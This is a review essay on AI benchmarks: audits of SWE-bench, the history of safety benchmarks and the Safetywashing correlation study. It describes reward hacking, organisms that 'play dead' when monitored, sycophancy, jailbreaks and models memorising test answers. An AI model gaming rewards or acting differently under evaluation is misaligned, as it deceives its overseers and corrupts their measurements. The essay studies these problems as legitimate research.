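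The problem is larger with language models because their makers claim abilities as broad as reasoning. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found weaknesses in how the benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

Hardt would reply that benchmarks are for ranking models, and a ranking needs much less support than a measurement. The order of the models on ImageNot is good evidence for his view. A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two network designs, but it is little use to a hospital or a newspaper. People outside the field mostly want to know what a model can do, which is also what companies announce when they publish a score.

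### Two audits of a coding test

SWE-bench shows how wide the gap can be even when a computer can check every answer. The benchmark, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. The organisers then run hidden tests that accompanied the human programmer's solution, and the model's fix has to pass them all.

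In 2024, OpenAI noticed that some of these tests rejected good solutions. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported scores on it for nearly every important new model.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and judged 59.4 per cent of the 138 to be faulty. The table also gives the faulty problems as a share of the whole benchmark.

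| Fault | Share of the 138 audited | Problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

At least 16.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. OpenAI audited only the problems on which o3 did badly, where faults were likely to be more common, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of the benchmark was broken. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, some of which might have the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that they accept a bad solution.

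In one faulty problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name. A programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

A model could pass such tests by remembering the original fix, and some models evidently did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option that the problem description never mentioned, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled which software version had introduced that option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns. All of them reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash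 did so for one problem after seeing only the problem's identification number.

The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, a gain of 30 problems. GPT-5.2 solved about that many of the nearly impossible problems. Earlier models may have solved some of those too, so memory may not explain the whole gain, but a rise of this size is poor evidence that models had become better programmers.

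OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer signs of memorized answers. Later in 2026 it audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. "Broken" may be a wider category than "unsolvable", so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

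Two attempts to replace a flawed version of a coding benchmark with a better one failed to eliminate tests that reject good solutions, even though the people behind the first attempt were looking for this fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI explained that the tests come from real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution. OpenAI has also built a benchmark called GDPval, for which specialists write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, but it admits that this takes a lot of resources. The fault is therefore limited to automatic benchmarks that need few resources, but these are also the ones that spread, because thousands of people can use them.

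### Ideas that have no score yet

Even a benchmark with no mistakes in it could do harm if researchers dropped every idea that scored badly at first. Lotfi and colleagues argue this by analogy with exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. Small bones in the jaws of early animals eventually became part of the mammalian ear, which was possible only because the animals had kept them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues think ideas work the same way, and that a field which judges everything by present scores will lose some ideas before anyone discovers their uses.

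One of their cases is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can retain information while processing a long sequence, such as a sentence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, when the field was moving to support vector machines, and its citations grew slowly for about a decade. It later ran in voice assistants used by very large numbers of people, and it sustained the line of research that led to the transformer.

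Neural translation also trailed statistical systems for a long time. The researchers who persisted developed attention, which lets a network weight earlier words by how much they matter for the next one. Attention became the basis of the transformer, which DeepMind later adapted to predict protein shapes. Nobody in the 1990s could have defended work on neural translation by saying it would help biologists.

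The third case is the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, with each improving in response to the other. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper was perhaps not strong enough for the conference, but it was accepted and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

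These cases support the critics less than they seem to. The generative adversarial network is close to a counterexample, since reviewers in 2014 accepted the paper without a winning benchmark score and other researchers took up the method. The LSTM and neural translation were adopted late, but both needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1997, and adoption might have taken just as long in a field without leaderboards. Lotfi and colleagues accept much of this for translation. They say that benchmark results eventually vindicated the neural systems, and that the harm was a delay.

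Lotfi and colleagues also answer two objections to their own argument. The first is that benchmarks have been so successful that it is hard to see what is wrong with them. They accept the success but think benchmarks get too much of the credit, writing that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted". Benchmarks can only select among methods that already exist. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a few stubborn people had kept working on them through two AI winters and the years of support vector machines, when there was little encouragement in the scores.

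The second objection is that nothing could prove the argument wrong, because nobody can observe an idea that died. The three examples Lotfi and colleagues give are all ideas that survived. They concede that they cannot say what the field has lost, and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will matter. They also cite a study of about 110,000 AI papers in which the variety of topics had stopped growing, which fits Koch and Peterson's account of a monoculture. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs and corporate funding helped cause this.

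The comparison with conservation is limited because biologists can count the species that disappear, but nobody keeps a register of abandoned ideas. Researchers could partly fill this gap by tracking papers that reviewers rejected for weak benchmark scores and counting how many later proved useful. Without such evidence, the argument rests mainly on a judgement about risk. Lotfi and colleagues say that if they are wrong, the field wastes some effort protecting unproductive work, but if they are right, it is discarding what it will need most. They think the danger is greatest for questions such as safety, where people have not agreed on what to measure.

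The critics would keep benchmarks, but they suggest that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and performance and accept the best from each list. A lottery could decide between nearly equal papers. Researchers with unusual ideas would get support for a limited time, and someone would later check what came of it. These proposals imply that the problem is judging work almost entirely by scores. A field could keep using benchmarks and still publish papers that do badly on them.

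Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) suggests in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that researchers state in their papers what an idea predicts about the behaviour of real models, and then look for that behaviour. For instance, a training technique called mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. If it works for the reason its inventors gave, a model's answers should change smoothly as one image turns into another. Researchers can check this on a small model without having to beat a benchmark score. He thinks that reviewers now favour large, complicated systems, and that this shuts out people with clear ideas and little money. His proposal would also supply the predictions that benchmark research lacks by Kuhn's standards, and researchers could then notice an anomaly when a model didn't behave as predicted.

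### When scores reach the ceiling

Saturation looks like the least harmful of these problems, since a benchmark on which everybody does well has in a sense done its job. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied sixty language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Lotfi and colleagues conclude from this work that saturation is now normal, and that researchers respond by making new benchmarks without asking whether something is wrong with how they evaluate models.

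Part of the harm comes from faulty items, which matter more as models improve. If 25 of a test's 500 problems are impossible because of the organisers' mistakes, a model that solves half the test fails on 250 problems, and only a tenth of those failures are the organisers' fault. A much better model that solves 465 fails on only 35, but 25 of those failures are the organisers' fault, so the test measures little of what the better model cannot do. This is one reason OpenAI found so many faults among the problems that o3 failed. The same would happen to any benchmark with a few faulty items, and hardly any large dataset is free of them. Dehghani and colleagues cite an estimate that 6 per cent of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing.

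Dehghani and colleagues describe the usual life cycle of a benchmark. It either catches on early, often with the help of a leaderboard, or fades away. If it catches on, any improvement attracts attention for a while. Then models match people or stop improving, most researchers lose interest, and a few go on competing for hundredths of a percentage point. Finally, someone releases a harder version. SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages of text, went through all of these stages and had a successor by 2018.

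SWE-bench Pro followed the same course much faster. Scale AI released it as a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would follow the benchmark on its public dashboard, and OpenAI recommended it to the whole industry. In eight months the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its index of coding ability. OpenAI then published its audit, naming no replacement and asking the industry to build new tests.

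The last of those scores is hard to interpret. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by memory, by luck or because the tests were too easy to satisfy. At least ten points of its score are therefore weak evidence of programming ability. The earlier rise from 23 per cent to about 70 is better evidence of real improvement, although memorized answers could have contributed to that too.

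Saturation need not stop the method from working, because organisers can always write a harder test, but it leaves less time to find out whether each test is any good. ImageNet was ten years old when Recht and colleagues rebuilt it and showed that its rankings could be trusted. But by the time OpenAI had finished checking SWE-bench Pro, the best models had already scored higher than its sound tasks could support.

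## Why did AI safety researchers adopt the benchmark method?

While critics were pointing out the faults of benchmarks, some AI safety researchers were trying to bring the method into their own field. They worried that future systems might pursue the wrong goals or deceive the people in charge of them. They thought that if they restated these worries as tasks with scores, ordinary machine-learning researchers would work on them. Others doubted that the problems people could already measure would be the ones that mattered later.

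### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that public discussion of extreme cases, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal, could make the debate needlessly speculative and imprecise. They looked instead for problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They illustrated five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggested experiments for each. In most of the experiments, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from rewards.

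| Problem | What the robot might do | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Have an agent move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if the reward is for seeing no mess | Let an agent distort its own view of the world, and look for training methods that stop it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because people cannot check every item | Show an agent its reward in only 10 per cent of its attempts at a balancing task |
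| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build a set of toy environments with different dangers |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Check whether a speech system knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

Side effects show how much work it takes to restate a worry in this way. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but she cannot list everything else it might break. She could penalise any difference between the room's current and starting states, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing the room. She could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That works only if doing nothing is harmless, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. She also has to decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant part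 of the room or a continual change to it.

Amodei and colleagues gave researchers a way to start on this problem, though they did not solve it. In a toy environment, a student could move the vases before each attempt and see whether the agent learned to leave them alone. Success there would be easy to recognise. But nobody could promise that a general solution existed, so the larger problem was not yet a puzzle in Kuhn's sense.

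For safe exploration, they proposed something very close to a benchmark: a set of environments for which researchers would try to develop one design that avoided catastrophe in all of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) took up several of the five problems in small simulated grids. Two existing learning algorithms learned to collect the reward they could see. As the researchers expected, they failed where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted, because neither algorithm had any way to handle such cases. The paper suggests that later versions could serve as a test suite for comparing the safety of different agents. An agent that misbehaves on a small grid is unlikely to be safe in an office, but good behaviour on the grid is much weaker evidence that an agent would be safe there.

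Amodei and colleagues also described a danger that applies to benchmarks. A designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper applies the law to robots, but researchers who compete for a safety score could also raise the score without making systems safer.

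### A longer list for academics

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended the list five years later and divided the work into four areas. Robustness research helps models withstand rare events and attacks, and monitoring research helps people notice hazards and inspect models. Alignment research aims to give models the right objectives and make sure they pursue them. Systemic safety research covers a model's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to find flaws in other software. The paper repeatedly calls for new tests, including benchmarks of unusual and extreme events. For example, a self-driving car should know what to do about a stop sign printed on a shirt.

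Hendrycks and colleagues wanted this work to start early. They cite a report for the US defence department, which found that about three-quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They add that even experts need time to find mistakes. In the nineteenth century, a peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, was accepted for years before someone found the flaw.

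An appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* rates twelve problems by importance, neglect and tractability. Anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs or behaviour, gets the top rating for tractability because a large research effort would probably produce results immediately. Working out what our values should be and avoiding unintended consequences get the lowest rating for tractability, and hardly anyone was publishing on either. The appendix nevertheless suggests that newcomers may do more good on popular problems that are ready to work on than on problems that still need a conceptual breakthrough, which is much the same way that Kuhn's scientists choose their problems.

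Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that simplified problems help drive progress, but they also warned researchers not to become too attached to one of them. Many people who studied attacks on image classifiers assumed that the attacker could make only tiny changes to a picture. But someone trying to get malicious software past a detector can change the software as much as they like, provided it still works. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study less restricted attackers as well.

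### The argument for measurable sub-problems

Hendrycks later explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been open to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside set out the underlying strategy in a series of essays on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety.

AI safety researchers began with machine learning's successes, such as predicting protein shapes and beating the best poker players. The field achieved these even though its institutions worked badly. In 2014 the organisers of one leading conference had two committees review some of the same papers, and each committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that the field succeeded because of its working habits. Its researchers reduce a distant goal to a small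 problem, agree on a measure, and then improve the score in many small steps. Hendrycks and Woodside compared such a problem to a wind tunnel, which simplifies the conditions of a bicycle race but still shows whether a bicycle is aerodynamic. They added that some problems, including some gridworlds, are too simple to be useful.

They also wanted to recruit more people. Much of the older work on AI safety was mathematical or philosophical, and they called it "pre-paradigmatic" because its researchers were still unsure which directions to pursue. They thought it would be hard to employ many people on such work. Thousands of machine-learning researchers already knew how to improve a benchmark score, and could do so without sharing anyone's views about the distant future.

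Another argument for working on benchmarks rather than techniques was that a benchmark can remain useful after the way people build AI changes. Most earlier techniques for recognising images became irrelevant after AlexNet, so someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method that people would still use in 2022. But she could have built a dataset that remained useful, or trained students who later trained others.

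The field's record may partly reflect which problems were ready to be solved. Protein prediction, poker and DARPA's speech contests all had answers that someone could check. Success on them is limited evidence about problems such as deception, where part of the difficulty is defining a correct answer.

Supporters of safety benchmarks saw this difficulty as a reason to start building them. Benchmarks were common in most of machine learning but rare in safety research, and good ones might not appear in time without a special effort.

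### How to design a safety benchmark

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* gives practical advice for that effort. Hendrycks, who directs the organisation, helped create several widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The organisation also ran SafeBench, a competition with prizes for new safety benchmarks.

The advice keeps four features of ordinary benchmarks. The first is a fixed set of tasks, which organisers should rarely update, so that scores remain comparable over time. The set should be large enough to detect a gain of one percentage point reliably, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples, according to the page. Whether that is enough depends on the models. If two models are each right about 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, a one-point lead is twice its standard error only with about 7,200 examples. About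 2,000 are enough if the models usually fail on the same examples, so that exactly one of them is right on 5 per cent of the test.

The Center for AI Safety also recommends that a benchmark have a single score. It calls refusing to average the results of different parts "a very bad idea", because researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark that gives them one number. This is probably true, but Dehghani and colleagues found that changing which SuperGLUE tasks went into the average could change which model came first. An average would also let good behaviour in one area offset dangerous behaviour in another.

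Researchers should be able to compare their results with a baseline. The page advises benchmark designers to test a simple method and then a better one, to show that progress is possible. The starting scores should be low, since people will ignore a problem that looks 90 per cent solved. Designers should also report the scores for humans and for random guessing.

The fourth feature is conference review. The Center for AI Safety expects some researchers to exploit a benchmark's peculiarities without making progress on the real problem, and hopes that reviewers will notice. It admits that reviewers will sometimes miss this, so it wants a benchmark's creators to keep publishing good work on it as an example.

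The advice also discourages designers from using human judges, who are slow and expensive. According to the page, a benchmark that needs them may lack a clear definition of good performance. This advice makes the method harder to apply to safety, because people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful or misleading. Designers who follow it have a reason to choose the parts of safety that a computer can score.

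### The rule against advancing capabilities

Hendrycks and Woodside added the condition, absent from ordinary benchmarks, that safety researchers should show by measurement that their methods do not also make a model more capable in general. A model that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents, but it may also be better at carrying out a harmful plan. A safety benchmark could therefore increase the danger if thousands of people raised their scores on it mainly by building more capable models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise warns that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and offers a form for researchers to analyse the risks of their own papers.

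Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of general ability and 40 on a safety benchmark. Among existing models, ten more points of ability usually come with five more points of safety. Method A raises ability to 70 and safety to 46. Method B leaves ability at 60 and raises safety to 44. A scores higher on safety, but five of its six extra points are the usual gain that comes with greater ability. B gains four points with no increase in ability, so Hendrycks and Woodside would prefer it.

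To apply the rule, researchers need a good measure of general ability, which they will usually have to take from ordinary benchmarks. If those benchmarks miss an important ability, a method could increase that ability without anyone noticing.

Other safety researchers thought the rule could be too strict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, makes the models more useful as well as better behaved. A researcher who avoided all such methods would give up some of the most realistic ways to make models safer, perhaps for only a small delay in the spread of AI. The disagreement is partly about how much a single safety project speeds up the rest of the field, which is very hard to measure.

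### Other ways to evaluate AI

Safety researchers could have followed a different tradition of evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six groups by their aims, methods and research cultures. It calls these groups paradigms, in a looser sense than Kuhn's.

| Tradition | What the evaluators want to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
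| Benchmarking | Compare systems under the same conditions | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying ability, as psychologists do | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Look for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities | 13 | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guarantee a minimum level of safety or reliability | 10 | 8% |
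| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | 4 | 3% |

A few papers belong to more than one group. The researchers chose papers for variety, so the shares are only a rough guide to the size of each tradition.

A benchmark usually gives an average, because its purpose is to compare systems. People who work on evals or verification often look for the worst case, because they care more about assurance that a system is safe than about how it ranks against others.

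Benchmarks were cheap, quick and familiar compared with the alternatives, each of which has its own difficulties. Engineers can sometimes prove that software meets its specification. Amodei and colleagues mention a successful effort to do this for the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but they thought such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning. Burden and colleagues likewise say that engineers seldom understand a general-purpose model well enough to verify it. Evals can uncover specific faults, but failing to find a fault does not show that none exists. Studies of real-world impact are slow, and may describe a model that its makers have already replaced. Companies that develop the most advanced models now commonly combine benchmarks with evals.

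### Will today's problems matter later?

Doubts about the strategy apply to any safety research on present-day models, but they are strongest for research that relies on benchmark scores. The most dangerous systems may have abilities that no current model has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because people have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Researchers may start too late if they wait until they can measure these abilities, but measuring what current models can do may lead them to study the wrong thing.

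*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives an example of how this could happen. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, simple programs that evolve inside a computer, came to detect when someone was monitoring them. They would "play dead" during the test and behave differently afterwards. A benchmark designed for models without this ability could give a reassuring score to a model that had it.

A second objection, from 2018, is that there is a "paradigmatic gap" between present safety research and the systems it is meant to protect us from. Here a paradigm is a technology and the usual ways of building and using it, not a theory in Kuhn's sense. In the 1890s, for example, New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure seriously threatened public health. A sensible engineer might have spent her career on better ways to remove it, but the problem disappeared when cars and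 electric trams replaced the horses.

Even where a problem remained, the old solutions often became obsolete. Horses and cars can both run people over, but studying runaway horses would not have led anyone to invent the airbag. AI researchers might likewise spend years learning to specify rewards for a kind of system that nobody builds any more. The objection implies that they should consider how closely their work depends on current technology, not that they should stop.

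The usual reply is that some problems will arise however people build AI. Amodei and colleagues expected experiments on modern systems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They argued that reward hacking has general causes. Designers can rarely observe everything they care about, so they reward a proxy, and a capable system may get the reward without doing what they wanted. This argument doesn't depend on the type of model, though a particular method of preventing reward hacking might depend on it.

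### What changed with language models

The move to large language models partly tests the objection. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that learn by trial and error, and many of their experiments used simple games and simulated rooms. Within a few years, the most capable models learned mainly by predicting text. By 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had to add problems missing from the earlier list. One was that a model may have abilities its makers do not know about. GPT-3, for instance, became able to do arithmetic as OpenAI made it larger, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

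The general problems have stayed relevant longer than the experiments. Reward hacking is still a concern when companies train language models on people's approval, because a model can win approval with a false answer that sounds right. Scalable oversight has become harder, since people now have to judge long answers they may not be able to check. Distributional shift still matters. Safe exploration seemed less urgent while models learned mainly from stored text, but becomes important again when companies train them to act on real computers.

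The objection was therefore right that particular set-ups would date quickly, but too pessimistic about the underlying problems. Its stronger claim remains untested because the technology has changed much less than transport did when cars replaced horses. Language models are still neural networks. Companies still train them by making many small adjustments and then release them, although according to the objection both practices might disappear within decades.

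A safety benchmark can outlast the models it was built for only if people still want later models to do the same task. ImageNet survived the change from support vector machines to neural networks because both kinds of model labelled photographs. A gridworld tests how an agent moves among squares. Researchers could describe the grid to a language model in words, but they would learn little from its moves about whether it gives honest medical advice.

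## Do safety benchmarks repeat the known faults?

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to show that their methods did more than make models more capable overall. In 2024 a team that included Hendrycks checked whether existing safety benchmarks could help show this. About half could not, because a model's safety score depended largely on how capable it was. Later studies have found other familiar faults in safety benchmarks, and some that matter little when a benchmark only measures ability.

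### One number for general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this without saying anything false, by training a larger model that scores higher on a safety benchmark and announcing the score.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of general ability. They made a table of models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

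They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, the model's capability score is

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

The weights maximise the variance of C, subject to their squares adding up to 1. Without that limit, bigger weights would always give a bigger variance. When the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest, the weights are similar and C is close to an average. Among 26 models trained for chat, this single score captured 70.8 per cent of the variance in the table. If the 12 benchmarks had been uncorrelated, it could have captured only a twelfth, or about 8 per cent.

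The last step was to compare the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. The table illustrates this with five invented models. Its last column refers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful.

| Invented model | Capability score | Truthfulness test (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
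|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 71 | 52 |
| B | 2.5 | 74 | 40 |
| C | 0.5 | 60 | 66 |
| D | −2.0 | 48 | 58 |
| E | −5.0 | 41 | 61 |

For n models without ties, the correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness test, only A and B swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the ranks differ by 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 32 and ρ is −0.6. A company that replaced model D with a more capable one could expect a better truthfulness score from the added capability alone, but it could not expect the new model to resist more jailbreaks.

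Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low. Their reference point for a high correlation is the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores correlate at about 0.82. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

### Which safety scores rise with ability

The table gives the main results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the scores so that a higher score always means safer behaviour.

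| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Everyday moral judgement | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Handling sentences chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 0.78 |
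| Coping with typos and rewording | AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 0.66; 0.46 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three methods of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
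| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

TruthfulQA is a good example of the problem. It asks questions that many people get wrong, and researchers have often used it to study honesty and deception. But a model that knows more will give more true answers, whether or not it is honest. TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the computing power used in training.

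Some of the other high correlations are less damning. GPQA's science questions are intended for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences. Few people would take either score by itself as proof that a model is safe. The estimate that around half of safety benchmarks track ability therefore depends partly on what Ren and colleagues counted as a safety benchmark.

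The WMDP result, at the other end of the table, was almost inevitable. The benchmark tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and its score is reversed, so models that know less score higher. The sycophancy result is more informative, because the test's design did not require the more capable models to agree with users more often.

Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can differ widely in how closely they correlate with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions, which give too little information to answer, and a second set that give enough. Scores on the second set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ included that set only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers still often presented it as a safety result. They conclude that researchers cannot determine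 by argument which benchmarks measure something distinct from capability, and should measure the correlation and publish it with every new benchmark.

With only 26 models, however, the correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.33 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6 even if the models were independent, and models from the same family are not. The results near the top and bottom of the table are reliable, but Discrim-Eval and AdvGLUE++ could easily belong on the same side of the 0.4 line.

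Sometimes a better metric removes the problem. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose model A is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives 80 per cent confidence. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. Model B is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

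The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms. If c is the stated confidence and a is the real accuracy at that confidence, the terms are (a − c)², which measures calibration error, and a(1 − a), which shrinks as accuracy rises above 0.5. Model A scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and model B scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores on MMLU. When they used the square root of the calibration term alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

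### Can a safety property improve with ability?

A surgeon who knows more anatomy will harm fewer patients, so hospitals treat that knowledge as part of safety. Similarly, a model that stops repeating a dangerous medical myth has become safer in that respect, even if the only cause was more training data. The correlation may suggest where the improvement came from, but the improvement is still real.

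Ren and colleagues can accept much of this, because their main argument is about how to spend effort. If a property improves whenever companies build more capable models, it will probably go on improving without help, and safety researchers could do more good on problems that remain or get worse. This is sensible advice, but it assumes the improvement will go far enough. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it doesn't show how well the best one does. Scores on a test about poisons could rank models exactly by ability while the best model still gave a dangerous answer one time in twenty.

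They go further and define AI safety research as work on goals that are separable in practice from general capability. Under that definition, a problem could stop belonging to safety research because scores on it had become more correlated with general capability, even if the remaining failures were as dangerous as before. What counts as safety research would also depend on which models people happened to have built. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, before it became almost indistinguishable from general performance.

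A correlation across models doesn't establish what caused the higher scores either. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. A researcher can avoid this problem by applying a safety method to one model and comparing its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues agree that such comparisons can be valid, but they doubt that researchers would keep making them. In earlier work on distorted images, researchers proposed metrics that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later papers gradually went back to metrics that did not.

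The best reply to the objection is that a more capable model may also be better at doing harm, which is the concern behind Hendrycks and Woodside's rule. A company that reports only a ten-point gain on ETHICS may leave out that the model has also learned more about making weapons. So it is fair to count moral knowledge as part of safety, but a higher ETHICS score alone should not be treated as evidence that the model has become less dangerous overall.

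Ren and colleagues warn against reading a low correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

### Newer models and tests of agents

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. About half of the models were released after October 2024. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. For the other 48, they asked whether tests of the same property ranked the models alike and tests of different properties ranked them differently.

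Safety benchmarks often failed this check. Benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main results were similar for older and newer models.

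In one BBQ question, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score treats both mistakes alike. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

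How a benchmark collects and grades answers also mattered. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model to grade answers predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were presented as measuring the same thing.

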